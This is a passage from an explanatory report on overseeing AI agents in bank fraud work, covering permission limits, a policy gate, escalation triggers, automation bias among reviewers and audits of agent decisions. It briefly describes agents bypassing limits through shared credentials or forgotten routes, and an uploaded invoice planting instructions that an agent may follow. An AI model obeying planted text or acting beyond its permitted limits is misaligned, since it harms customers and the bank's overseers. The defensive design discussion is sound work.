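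A long queue can also increase fraud, because analysts under pressure may release payments after only a glance. The bank then loses the careful check that was its reason for leaving the decision to people.

The rule makes sense for a new agent whose accuracy the bank does not yet know. It is hard to justify as a permanent rule for small payments that the agent can judge well. A bank can also reduce the harm from holds in three ways, each suited to a different kind of fraud.

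**Short holds that expire** prevent a payment from being forgotten, but the bank must decide what happens when the hold ends. If payments then go through automatically, and holds last four hours while the queue takes five, every fraudulent payment the bank had held would go through before an analyst saw it. Automatic release is therefore suitable only for payments with a low enough expected loss. For others, the bank can cancel the payment when the hold expires, leave the money in the account and tell the customer how to order the payment again. She may still miss a deadline, but she knows where her money is and can try another way to pay.

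**Partial restrictions** work well when a thief has taken over an account. The bank can block new payees and changes to contact details while wages still arrive and existing bills still go out. This works because the thief usually wants to send the money to an account the customer has never paid. The bank should also block payees added shortly before the suspicious activity, in case the thief has already added his own account. Blocking new payees works poorly against a money mule, who may regularly send money to the same criminals. The bank can instead hold the suspicious deposit and leave the rest of the balance available.

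**Release after fresh confirmation** is best for card fraud. After the hold begins, the bank asks the customer about the particular purchase on a device she registered well before the suspicious activity. If she says yes, ordinary software can lift the hold without any judgement by the agent. The confirmation should name the amount and the shop so that nobody can reuse it for another purchase. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes requests that would be fine on their own but are unsafe after a caller has failed an identity check. The gate should therefore refuse a release after several failed confirmations, even if a later one succeeds.

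Confirmation gives much less protection against scams, because a victim like the customer who sent $4,800 to a "safe account" will readily confirm the payment. For a transfer to a new payee, an analyst should treat the customer's answer as one piece of evidence.

### An example of a permission table

The table shows how a bank might turn these arguments into limits. The numbers are illustrative and assume a bank with about 100 alerts an hour. The hourly caps apply to all the bank's agents together. The bank would have to shorten any hold that exceeded the legal time limit in its country.

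| Action | Agent's authority | Value limit | Maximum duration | Hourly cap | Approver | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a case note | Acts alone | None | Permanent | 500 | None | It moves no money, and the agent cannot overwrite older notes |
| Hold a transfer | Acts alone | None, but an analyst gets an immediate warning above $10,000 | 4 hours | 40 | None | A stolen transfer is usually gone for good |
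| Extend that hold | Acts alone once | Same as above | 24 hours in total | 20 | Analyst for anything longer | The harm grows with time |
| Hold a card | Acts alone | None | 12 hours, or until the customer confirms | 40 | None | The customer can end it herself |
| Release a transfer to a payee the customer has paid before | Acts alone | $250 | Cannot be reversed | 20 | None | The possible loss is small |
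| Release any other transfer | Acts after approval | $10,000 with one approver | Cannot be reversed | 30 | Analyst; also a senior analyst above the limit | The loss may be large |
| Block new payees on an account | Acts after approval | None | 72 hours | 10 | Analyst | Wages and existing bills continue |
| Block a whole account | Recommends | None | 24 hours, then a new decision | 5 | Supervisor | The customer may be unable to buy food or pay rent |
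| Close an account | Drafts a report | None | Permanent | 2 | Specialist and supervisor | The decision is rarely urgent and hard to undo |

The table sets a value limit for releases but not for holds, because delaying a $600 rent payment may do more harm than delaying a $6,000 payment for a car. A time limit is therefore more useful for holds.

The $250 limit follows from the earlier cost formula. If a wrongful hold costs $40, the bank should hold a $250 payment only when its probability of fraud exceeds 40 / 290, or about 14%. That is roughly the share of fraud among all alerts in the earlier example. For smaller payments, releasing the average flagged payment would therefore cost less than holding it, even if the agent added no information. Limiting the permission to familiar payees should reduce the risk further.

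A bank can use the table to calculate the worst case before it gives the agent any power. Let V be the value limit for a release, C the hourly cap and T the number of hours before somebody notices a problem. The most that the agent can lose is:

maximum loss = V × C × T

With a limit of $250 per payment and a cap of 20 releases an hour, the agent can release at most $5,000 an hour. If every release were fraudulent and nobody noticed for ten hours, the bank and its customers would lose up to $50,000. If that is too much, the bank can lower the limit or the cap, or monitor the agent more closely at night.

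The same method gives the largest number of customers the agent could affect with holds at once. The agent can place up to 40 four-hour holds an hour, so up to 160 transfers could be in their first hold at the same time. It can also extend up to 20 holds an hour by 20 hours each, which adds up to 400 more. Extensions can therefore affect many more customers than first holds, even though their hourly cap is half as high.

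Deciding whether an analyst's approval is a real check or a formality is a separate problem, and the table cannot solve it.

### Credentials, repeated requests and shared caps

These limits work only if the agent cannot bypass them. If a bank gives an agent an analyst's login, the payment system cannot tell the two apart, and the agent can do everything the analyst can. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) distinguishes what a credential permits from what a particular agent should do for a particular task. It proposes that the system's owner set the most that any agent may do, and that the team building an agent be able to narrow its permissions but not widen them.

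A fraud agent should therefore have its own credential, which lets it read case files and send requests to the gate. Only the gate should hold the credential needed to change payments. The bank also has to look for forgotten routes around the gate, such as an old file-upload system that can still lift holds. Raghav and colleagues note that their architecture cannot govern an action that never passes through it. They recommend listing every route by which an agent could affect outside systems, then putting each one behind the gate, blocking it or explicitly accepting the risk.

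The gate also needs to guard against repeated requests. Payment software recognises a duplicate by its reference number, but an agent that tries again may not reuse that number. The gate can therefore build the number itself from the case, the payment and the action. A second request to refund $640 on the same case then gets the same number as the first, and the payment system ignores it. If the customer is due a second refund, a person can approve it.

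A request that times out should still count towards the hourly cap. *Agenra* (2026) uses this rule because the action may have succeeded even though the agent received no answer. Otherwise, an agent capped at 20 releases an hour could make 20 confirmed releases and several more that timed out but still went through. However, a faulty payment system could use up the whole allowance without releasing anything. The remaining requests then go to analysts, which delays them but does not lose money.

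The bank needs one shared count of actions for all its agents. If ten copies of an agent each have a cap of 20 releases, together they can make 200. The gate must also reserve a place in the count before it allows an action. Otherwise, two agents that request a release at the same moment could both see 19 of 20 places taken and both go ahead.

Shared records can reveal problems that no single request would show. For example, the gate can count how often the bank has held and released the same payment, and send the payment to a person after the second reversal. This would end the loop described earlier, in which a fraud agent and a customer-service agent kept undoing each other's work. Raghav and colleagues propose rules based on such combined counts as an extension, but have not tested them.

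Caps on holds can help criminals. Someone could send 40 small, suspicious-looking payments to use up the agent's hourly allowance, then send the large ones. When the agent reaches this cap, the bank's older rules and scores should therefore keep placing holds, and the gate should alert a manager, who can raise the cap if the attack is real. A cap on releases can be strict because any requests beyond it wait for an analyst.

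### From shadow mode to limited action

A bank should give the agent these permissions one at a time. It can begin by replaying closed cases, then use shadow mode, in which the agent investigates live alerts and the bank records what the agent would have done. The gate should also run in shadow mode so the bank can find bad rules before they affect customers.

| Stage | What the agent can do | When it can move up | When it should move back |
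| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | Investigates closed cases | It makes better decisions than a simple cut-off on the fraud score | Not applicable |
| Shadow mode | Investigates live alerts without acting | Its choices would have saved money once victims had time to report fraud | Live results are clearly worse than the replay |
| Approval | Requests actions for an analyst to approve | Independent checks find few bad proposals and none for the wrong customer | Errors exceed the agreed rate |
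| Limited holds | Holds transfers and cards alone on 5% of alerts | Complaints and waiting times stay within agreed limits | Wrongful holds or the analysts' queue grow beyond those limits |
| Limited releases | Releases small transfers alone on 5% of alerts, then 25% | Losses stay below the savings for several months | Losses exceed the agreed amount, or the agent gets around a limit |

The bank should set the conditions for leaving each stage before that stage begins, including how many cases it needs to observe. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on the project may decide that disappointing results are good enough. The condition for leaving shadow mode can be the bank's own version of the earlier eight-to-one ratio of legitimate to fraudulent releases.

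If the bank judges the agent's choices after a week, many scam payments will still look legitimate because the victims won't have reported them yet. Raghav and colleagues suggest a "maturity gate", which stops a bank from promoting or retraining a model until enough time has passed to know the outcomes.

The same paper suggests recording the outcome as unknown when the bank refuses a payment and never learns whether it was fraudulent. It also suggests letting a small random sample of suspicious payments through, which would give the bank an unbiased estimate of how often its holds are wrong. The bank would knowingly be exposing some customers to fraud, so it should limit the sample to small payments and promise in advance to refund any losses.

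Shadow mode also cannot show how criminals will adapt, since they have nothing to respond to until the agent starts acting. The bank should therefore let the agent act on a small share of alerts first and compare the results with those of similar alerts that analysts handled during the same weeks.

It should be easier to reduce the agent's permissions than to expand them. The gate can lower a permission automatically when the agent reaches a limit on losses or errors, but a person should decide when to restore it. The bank can lower permissions for one action at a time, so an agent that releases the wrong payments may still be allowed to place four-hour holds.

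The agent should go back to shadow mode after a new version of the model is installed or the software around it changes in an important way. Huyut tested one model with five different setups, and it handled between 82.1% and 93.6% of cases correctly. It had the lowest result of the four models when it had to search for the bank's rules, and the highest when a reviewer checked its actions. Changing how an agent finds the rules can therefore affect how well it works, even if the supplier has not changed the model.

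## When should a person decide, and can that person check the agent?

When the policy gate sends a request to an analyst, the customer is safer only if the analyst answers in time and can tell a good proposal from a bad one. The bank also has to send the analyst the right cases. Value limits and caps catch some of them, such as a release above $250, but a $200 payment can also need an analyst's review if the customer is making it under threat.

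### What should send a case to a person?

The table lists seven triggers for escalation, with illustrative figures. Ordinary software can check for most of these triggers, so the bank doesn't have to rely on the agent to notice them.

| Trigger | Example | Why a person should decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent and the fraud score disagree | The agent proposes to release a payment that scored 80 out of 100 | One of them is wrong, and the agent's written reason may not show which |
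| High value | A release above the agent's limit | A single mistake is expensive |
| Signs of coercion or vulnerability | A message about a "safe account", or a second voice on the call | The customer may confirm a payment she does not really want to make |
| A lasting restriction | Any block that stops wages or lasts more than 24 hours | The harm grows each day |
| Conflicting evidence | The customer says she has paid this builder before, but the bank has no record of it | She may be lying, or she may have paid from another bank |
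| Suspected manipulation | An uploaded invoice contains instructions to an AI system | The agent may already have followed them |
| The customer objects | She replies to the hold message that the payment is her rent | She may know something that the records do not show |

Coercion is the hardest of these triggers to detect, because a language model usually has to find it in a chat or call transcript and will miss some cases. The bank can let the model add an escalation but not cancel one that another trigger caused.

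If the bank suspects that someone has planted text to manipulate the agent, the analyst should work from the original messages and payment records, since that text may have distorted the agent's summary. Running the agent again is a poor check because it may follow the same planted instructions.

A disagreement trigger misses cases where the agent and the score make the same mistake, so the bank should also send analysts a random sample of cases that set off no trigger.

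### Why the agent's own doubt is not enough

It would be simpler to let the agent ask for help when it is unsure, but Sharma's agent never used that option.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a rule for when an agent ought to escalate. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, c the cost of a person's review and w the cost of a mistake. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w, and escalating costs c, so the agent should escalate when:

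p < 1 − c / w

If a review costs $10 (c) and a mistake costs $250 (w), the agent should escalate unless it is at least 96% likely to be right. This assumes that the reviewer is never wrong. If the reviewer is wrong with probability e, and those mistakes also cost w, escalating costs c + e × w on average and the threshold falls to 1 − c / w − e. For a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 86%. A bank with weak reviewers therefore gains less from escalation than the 96% threshold suggests.

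DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction would be for that type of case, then asked it to choose between acting and escalating. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company, escalated half the time when it was 91%. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted this threshold.

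Without that information, the models had to estimate their own accuracy, and their estimates were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. A fraud agent that looks well calibrated on average could similarly underestimate its accuracy on card payments and overestimate it on scams.

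When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation, and let it reason for longer, the share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. Training another small model on worked calculations made its choices almost perfect, as long as somebody supplied the accuracy figure. But a bank with a reliable figure can do this calculation in ordinary software. The eight models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a bank would have to measure the newer models' thresholds itself.

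Agents can also be overconfident about longer work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 programming tasks and asked other agents, built on the same models, to estimate whether the work was correct. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 22% of the tasks but predicted a 77% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident during 97% of its tasks, but this was not a useful warning of failure because its confidence fell slightly more in the tasks that succeeded.

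An agent may state its doubt accurately and still not act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty correctly but then acted as if mistakes had almost no consequences, even when the penalties were severe. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the models' inflated confidence to a small group of components that respond little to whether the answer is right. The bank can use the agent's doubt as an eighth trigger, but it should never skip the other seven because the agent is confident.

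### Who receives the case, and by when?

An escalation needs to go to someone with the authority to decide, and it needs a deadline before the hold ends. The table uses the example permissions from the previous section, where the agent can hold a transfer for four hours and extend the hold once, to 24 hours in total.

| Person | Receives | May decide | Time limit | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
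| Analyst | The original messages, the payment history, the fraud score and the agent's proposal | To refuse a payment, release one of up to $10,000, or block new payees | 2 hours | The hold continues and the case goes to a senior analyst |
| Senior analyst | The same file, with the analyst's notes and the point in dispute | Larger releases, and cases of suspected coercion | 1 more hour | The agent extends the hold and the case goes to the duty manager |
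| Duty manager | The case, and what the customer stands to lose, such as wages or rent | To block or unblock a whole account, and to call in more staff | 1 hour | No full block begins, and narrower measures stay in place |
| Financial-crime reporting officer | The facts behind a suspicion that somebody is handling criminal money | Whether to report it, and whether the law prevents a release | The same day for a held payment; the legal deadline for a report | A deputy takes over, and the money stays where it is if the law forbids its release |
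| Owner of the agent | Cases in which the agent was wrong, manipulated or over its limits | To reduce the agent's permissions | 1 hour if somebody may be manipulating it | The gate makes the agent wait for approval of that action |

Most cases end with the analyst, but the $4,800 transfer goes further. The analyst reads the message about a "safe account" and phones the customer, who insists on paying. Because this looks like coercion, a senior analyst calls her back and asks an open question, such as "Who suggested moving the money?" A scammer may have taught her to answer "yes" to "Did you make this payment?", but the whole story is harder to rehearse. The senior analyst refuses the transfer. Two other customers have paid the same account, so the facts also go to the reporting officer.

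The reporting officer and the agent's owner have separate jobs and are not the next two managers in the chain. A duty manager who wants to unblock an account for a customer in hardship cannot overrule a legal ban on moving the money. The agent's owner should not decide individual payments, because someone responsible for its success has a reason to defend its decisions. If the same error may have affected many customers, the owner starts the bank's incident procedure.

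### What happens to the payment when time runs out?

If a hold expires before anyone has reviewed the payment, the bank can use the earlier cost formula to decide whether to release or cancel it. F is now the harm to an honest customer whose payment does not arrive.

Suppose the $4,800 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, and cancelling it would cost an honest customer $200. Releasing it costs $480 on average (10% of $4,800) and cancelling it costs $180 (90% of $200), so the bank should cancel it. If a $300 payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent and cancelling it would cost an honest customer $40, releasing it costs $15 on average and cancelling it costs $38, so the bank should release it. In either case, the bank should tell the customer in advance what will happen and when.

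Automatic release also gives criminals a reason to flood the queue, since any held payment that isn't reviewed in time goes through. The bank can limit this by cancelling unreviewed payments to any payee that appears in several open alerts.

In Brazil, a bank may hold a suspicious payment on Pix, the national instant-payment system, for only 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated the system in *PixSim*, assuming that a payment goes through if no analyst reviews it in time. In the simulation, 52% of alerts expired before review when the bank spread its analysts' hours evenly over the day, but only 2% did when it scheduled the same number of hours to match the arrival of alerts. A case cannot realistically pass through three people in 30 minutes, so the first analyst would need the authority to decide it.

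### How many analysts does this take?

As an illustration, take a larger bank with 10,000 alerts a day. If 3% of them need a person and each takes 12 minutes, the work is:

10,000 × 0.03 × 12 minutes = 3,600 minutes = 60 hours

An analyst who has six hours a day for casework and spends 12 minutes on each case can handle 30 cases a day, so the bank needs ten analysts for 300 cases. If an attack triples the share of escalated alerts from 3% to 9%, there are 900 cases a day, which take 180 hours and require 30 analysts. Ten analysts would have to leave 600 cases unanswered or spend only four minutes on each case.

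These figures assume that reviewers are busy all the time. Zeimarani and colleagues sized their standard team to be busy 80% of the time, which here would mean 75 hours of staffing for 60 hours of work. Reviewing a random 1% of the other 9,700 alerts would add 97 cases and about 19 hours of work. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of 12 minutes per case, which allows for a phone call to the customer. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed a median of six minutes and found no public source for the true figure.

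A bank under attack could escalate fewer cases as the queue grows. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated this flexible rule and a fixed rule that blocked the riskiest payments automatically and sent the next group to analysts. With a full team of six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22% under the flexible one. With three analysts, they lost about 32% under the fixed rule and 31% under the flexible one, so neither rule made up for the missing staff. In the smaller team, 77% of alerts expired under the fixed rule, compared with 12% under the flexible rule, which raised fewer alerts. The simulation assumes how accurate analysts are, including that they stop only 55% of the scams they review, so its exact percentages mean little for a real bank.

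The bank can also catch more fraud with the same team by choosing which analyst reviews which case. Suppose one analyst catches 80% of scams and 90% of account takeovers, while her colleague catches 50% and 85%. She is better at both, but if one case of each kind arrives and each analyst has time for only one, she should take the scam. Together they will then catch 1.65 frauds on average, compared with 1.40 if they swapped cases.

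In learning to defer, an algorithm decides whether a model or a particular person should handle each case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) pointed out that early methods would overload the best analysts, because they gave each case to whoever was likely to be most accurate. *FiFAR* (2023) provided a dataset of fraud alerts with decisions from 50 simulated analysts and a limit on each analyst's workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) added the different costs of missed fraud and false alarms. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) let people's accuracy change with their workload and reported better results than methods that treat it as constant. An analyst may well review her fiftieth case of the day less accurately than her fifth, but a bank would have to measure this in its own staff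 before it could use such a method.

### Do reviewers catch the agent's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. One way to measure it is to count how often people change a right answer after seeing wrong advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes in a study of pathologists' work.

The most relevant fraud experiment predates today's agents. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues asked three professional analysts to review real orders from an online retailer, 500 under each condition. Most of the orders had fraud scores in the uncertain middle range, and 15% were fraudulent.

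| What the analysts saw | Average time | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders rejected | Cases escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order details only | 79 seconds | 49% | 19% | 5.9% |
| Details and fraud score | 51 seconds | 49% | 12% | 2.2% |
| Details, score and an explanation | 58 to 67 seconds | 38% to 41% | 8% to 12% | 2.6% to 3.2% |

The score made the analysts faster and spared some honest customers, but it did not help them catch more fraud. They also escalated less than half as often. The explanations, which listed the six features that had most affected the score, slowed them again without significantly improving their decisions. The lower share of frauds caught was not statistically significant either. Yet the analysts felt more confident when they had an explanation. When the researchers substituted randomly chosen features, the analysts rated the information as worse but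 performed about as well and did not escalate more.

An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), found that explanations improved accuracy. But half the orders in its sample were fraudulent, and it counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate and weighted mistakes by their cost, which makes their result more relevant to a bank. Their study still had only three analysts, and it explained decisions with lists of features, which are much less persuasive than a paragraph from a language model.

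Newer experiments have tested written explanations, though not on fraud. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. The model's explanations made them more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

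*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found more benefit from explanations. On questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, people overcame 47.5% of the model's errors when they read its explanation and 27.5% when they saw only its answer. With explanations, they answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with the model's 60%. But in *From Text to Trust* (2025), a model's written analysis made no significant difference when people predicted incomes or whether offenders would reoffend.

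A likely reason for the conflict is that some explanations are much easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question's text, but has no similar way to check a prediction that a stranger will reoffend. In a fraud case, an analyst can quickly confirm that the customer wrote "safe account", but she cannot easily judge whether a distance of 0.014 to a legitimate transaction means anything. The agent's reasons should therefore consist of claims that she can check in the records.

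### Making the review a real check

An analyst can record her own decision before she sees the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it also removes most of the time the recommendation saves. A bank could require it for whole-account blocks and for a random tenth of other cases. Once the true outcomes are known, the bank can count how often the agent's advice led her to change a right decision to a wrong one.

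**Planted test cases.** The bank adds made-up cases in which the agent's proposal is wrong, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If 2% of the 300 daily cases are tests, analysts see six a day, or 120 in 20 working days. If they catch 84, the bank can estimate that they catch 70% of such mistakes, give or take about eight percentage points. The tests take 72 minutes of work a day. They must resemble the agent's real mistakes, because analysts could otherwise learn to recognise the tests. The gate must also prevent approved test cases from changing real accounts.

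**Minimum review times.** The bank can disable the approval button for a set time, such as two minutes, but an analyst can spend that time on another case. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, research findings are mixed on whether time pressure increases automation bias. Treating short reviews as a warning sign is more useful than enforcing a minimum. An analyst who approves a release after eight seconds has probably not read the chat, and the system can record whether she opened it.

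**Showing the evidence against the proposal.** The file puts the best reasons to reject the proposal beside the agent's own reasons. In Sharma's case of the 411,566.70 withdrawal, these would have been the high score and the nine different senders. In the 2025 experiment with 308 people, participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained visible inconsistencies. A second agent can look for objections. When Kaddour and colleagues told their reviewing agents to find faults, the share of failed tasks that the agents confidently rated as successes fell from 72% to 45%. But for one of the three models, the instruction only lowered every estimate by about the same amount. If the file contains a weak objection to every proposal, analysts will soon stop reading the objections.

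Planted cases are the most useful of the four remedies to start with, because they show whether the bank has a problem and whether another remedy has reduced it. Having reviewers judge a case before they see the agent's answer has the best evidence for reducing over-reliance, so the bank can save it for the decisions that do the most harm.

Small details of the screen also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If an analyst can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to reject, the bank is encouraging her to approve. Links to the evidence help only those who open them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people do. The screen should therefore show the customer's message instead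 of a link to it.

The way analysts are managed can undo all of this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight is a problem of organisational design first and screen design second. If an analyst's bonus depends on how many cases she closes, she will find a way to rush through them however the screen is designed.

### How does a customer reach someone who can lift a restriction?

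Analysts will miss some wrongful restrictions, and the customer is often the first to know. Bank of America's frozen benefit accounts showed the harm that can follow when the people who answer the phone cannot change anything. Gabani lists appeals among the least developed areas of research on language models in fraud work, and finds that only three of 18 fraud sources reported any evidence from reviewers or users. The appeal route below is therefore an untested proposal.

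When the bank restricts an account, it should tell the customer what she can still do with it, when the bank will next review the case, and how to object. The message should include a case number and a phone number, since a customer locked out of the app can't use its chat. Whoever answers the phone should check her identity against details the bank held before the suspicious activity began, because a thief may also ask the bank to lift a restriction. If she says she can't pay for food, rent or medicine, the case should go straight to the duty manager, who can unblock the account or, where the law allows, let essential payments through.

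The person who decides a customer's objection should not have approved the original restriction, and should read the customer's explanation before the agent's. The bank might allow four hours for hardship cases and one business day for others. If nobody decides in time, the bank could reduce a full block to a block on new payees, unless the reporting officer has found a legal reason to keep the full block. An objection should not automatically release a payment, because a victim coached by a scammer will object as strongly as an honest customer.

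Once a suspicion report exists, the secrecy rules let staff discuss the restriction with the customer, but not the report or a request for the authorities' consent. It is safest if the employee on the phone doesn't know about either, because an employee who knows can reveal it by hesitating.

The bank should promise every customer an update by a fixed date, rather than a decision, so that its promise is the same whether or not a report exists. The duty manager can then send each objection to the reporting officer, who says only whether the restriction can end. An honest customer may still wait without learning why, and better wording cannot fix that. The reporting officer can at least review the case again whenever the customer sends new evidence.

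### An agent that questions distressed customers

Some banks also want software to handle the first conversation with a customer. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the British bank NatWest built for customers who report a suspicious payment. The agent asks questions in a chat, summarises the facts and classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, so that the customer reaches the right team. The classification can also affect the customer's refund rights. The agent does not hold payments or restrict accounts.

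A second agent monitors the conversation for signs that it should end, such as a customer who wants to stop or seems vulnerable. If it finds one, it directs the customer to another route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. Other filters block attempts to manipulate the agent, questions about the bank's internal processes and messages in languages other than English.

The researchers tested the agent mainly on about 3,000 simulated customers built from transcripts of real phone calls and past case records. With GPT-5, its classifications were 30.6% more accurate than those of the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's specialists played the customers, the improvement was 16%. The paper does not give either system's accuracy. If the old menu were right 60% of the time, a relative gain of 30.6% would bring the agent to about 78%, and more than one customer in five would still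 reach the wrong team.

The second agent found more than 90% of the conversations it should have handed over, so it may have missed almost one in ten. The test relied on set trigger phrases, which a frightened customer may not use. GPT-4.1, which the researchers used as an automatic judge, agreed with human raters only about 60% of the time on whether the agent showed empathy. Random guessing would give 50% agreement on such yes-or-no questions.

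Atreya and colleagues call the agent "deployed" but report no results from live customers. The satisfaction ratings come from the bank's specialists, and a simulated customer has no money at stake. Before relying on the agent, the bank would need to know how many real customers gave up before reaching a person, and what happened to those whose messages the language filter blocked.

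## How does a bank notice a failing agent, stop it and repair the damage?

An agent can respond promptly and complete its tool calls without error while releasing payments to criminals or blocking honest customers. Greenberg Traurig's list of risks in the OCC's framework includes systems that stay operational while taking inappropriate actions, and the firm advises banks to plan for incorrect operation as well as outages. To notice incorrect operation, a bank has to find out how the agent's decisions turned out, which for many decisions happens late or never.

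### Why mistakes stay hidden

When an agent releases a fraudulent payment, the bank usually learns of it from the victim. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long this takes in a real card system. Only 1% of the blocks on defrauded cards came within an hour of the first fraud, and a large majority came within a week to ten days. Formal disputes come later, generally nearly a month after the payment, according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020). Some cardholders never notice the fraud, and others dispute payments that were not fraudulent.

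Customers report fraud but don't report that a payment was genuine, so a genuine payment mostly gets that label only after a fixed waiting period, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains. If an update on 1 March makes the agent release twice as many frauds, few victims will have complained by 4 March. Counting every unreported payment as legitimate would then make the agent look much better than it is. Counting only payments with a known outcome would make it look much worse, because almost all of those are frauds. The bank should therefore compare payments of the same age, for instance by tracking what share of each day's releases customers report within ten days.

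Refused payments are a bigger problem, because a prevented fraud has no victim to report it. An honest customer may complain, or may pay with another bank's card and say nothing. Suppose the agent refuses 100 payments, 70 of them legitimate, and 20 customers complain. The bank knows of 20 mistakes, and waiting another month will not reveal the other 50. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that an estimate is only late if the delay is unrelated to both the model's decision and the true outcome, but is biased if outcomes are missing because the model rejected the cases.

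The analysts' ordinary work doesn't fill this gap. They can contact only a few cardholders a day, and they choose the riskiest transactions, according to *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018). The bank therefore learns little about the payments that the agent classed as harmless. It learns more about the agent when an analyst calls about one of these payments instead, but the analyst might have caught a fraud in that time.

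### Getting the missing outcomes

The simplest remedy is to have an experienced analyst review a random sample of the agent's completed actions. Software picks the sample, and the analyst decides each case again from the original records, without seeing the agent's answer. The sample has to be random because analysts who choose their own cases will mostly pick the suspicious ones.

These reviews take up time that the agent was supposed to save. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated this trade-off on public data, including about 334,000 online payments. The system could approve payments automatically only where random audits had shown that fraud among them was below 2%. When it audited 5% of payments, people had to review 27.0% of all payments, because evidence of low fraud built up slowly and analysts kept making more of the decisions. When it audited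 10%, people reviewed 23.2%. When it audited 30%, they reviewed 37.6%, because the audits themselves added so many reviews. The best audit rate varied between datasets, so a bank would have to find its own.

Deng's simulated audits were always correct, but real experts make mistakes. In the earlier experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, professional analysts caught only about half of the frauds. The bank should therefore compare the experts' answers with later fraud reports. It can also review the same account again the next day. In the card system from 2022, about 78% of defrauded accounts had two more transactions within a day of the first fraud, so reviewers will often have new evidence long before the victim calls.

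The bank needs a comparison group to tell whether it would have done better without the agent, because expert review doesn't show this. In that group, analysts and rules decide a random share of alerts without the agent's help. If fraud losses rise only among the agent's cases, the agent is the likely cause, but an equal rise in both groups probably comes from a new wave of crime.

A comparison group is a slow way to detect a failing agent. If the earlier bank, with 10,000 alerts a day, keeps 1% of them away from the agent, its analysts must decide 100 extra cases a day, which takes 20 hours at 12 minutes each. After 30 days, the bank has 3,000 cases decided without the agent. If fraud got through in 1.0% of those and in 1.5% of the agent's cases, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But the bank must also wait for victims to report fraud, so it gets the result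 after six weeks or more. The group also keeps analysts in practice for when the agent is switched off.

The bank can estimate what share of the payments it refuses are fraudulent by letting a small random sample of flagged payments through, as Raghav and colleagues suggested. Suppose it allows 30 flagged card purchases a day, each under $50, or 900 a month. If 14% are fraudulent, the bank refunds at most 126 × $50, or $6,300, and learns the share of fraud among such purchases to within about two percentage points.

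This is ethically difficult because the customers never agreed to take part. The bank should refund every loss and contact them the same day instead of waiting to see whether they notice the fraud. It should exclude payments with any sign of coercion, payments to payees other customers have reported, and money the law forbids it to move.

These limits exclude most scam payments, where the bank would learn the most from the sample. For an ordinary card purchase, the bank can refuse the payment and then ask the customer whether she made it, which gives nearly the same information without paying a thief. A bank should therefore start by phoning a random sample of customers whose payments it refused, and let payments through only if too many of those calls go unanswered.

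### How many clean checks are enough?

Suppose experts check n random actions and find no mistakes. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the bank finds the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

If the experts find no mistakes in 600 checks, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 / 600, or 0.5%. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs 3,000 checks with no mistakes. (The exact formula, which Deng also uses, gives 598 and 2,995.) Each mistake the experts find raises the number of checks needed.

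| Mistakes found | Checks needed for a 0.5% limit | Checks needed for a 0.1% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 6,300 |

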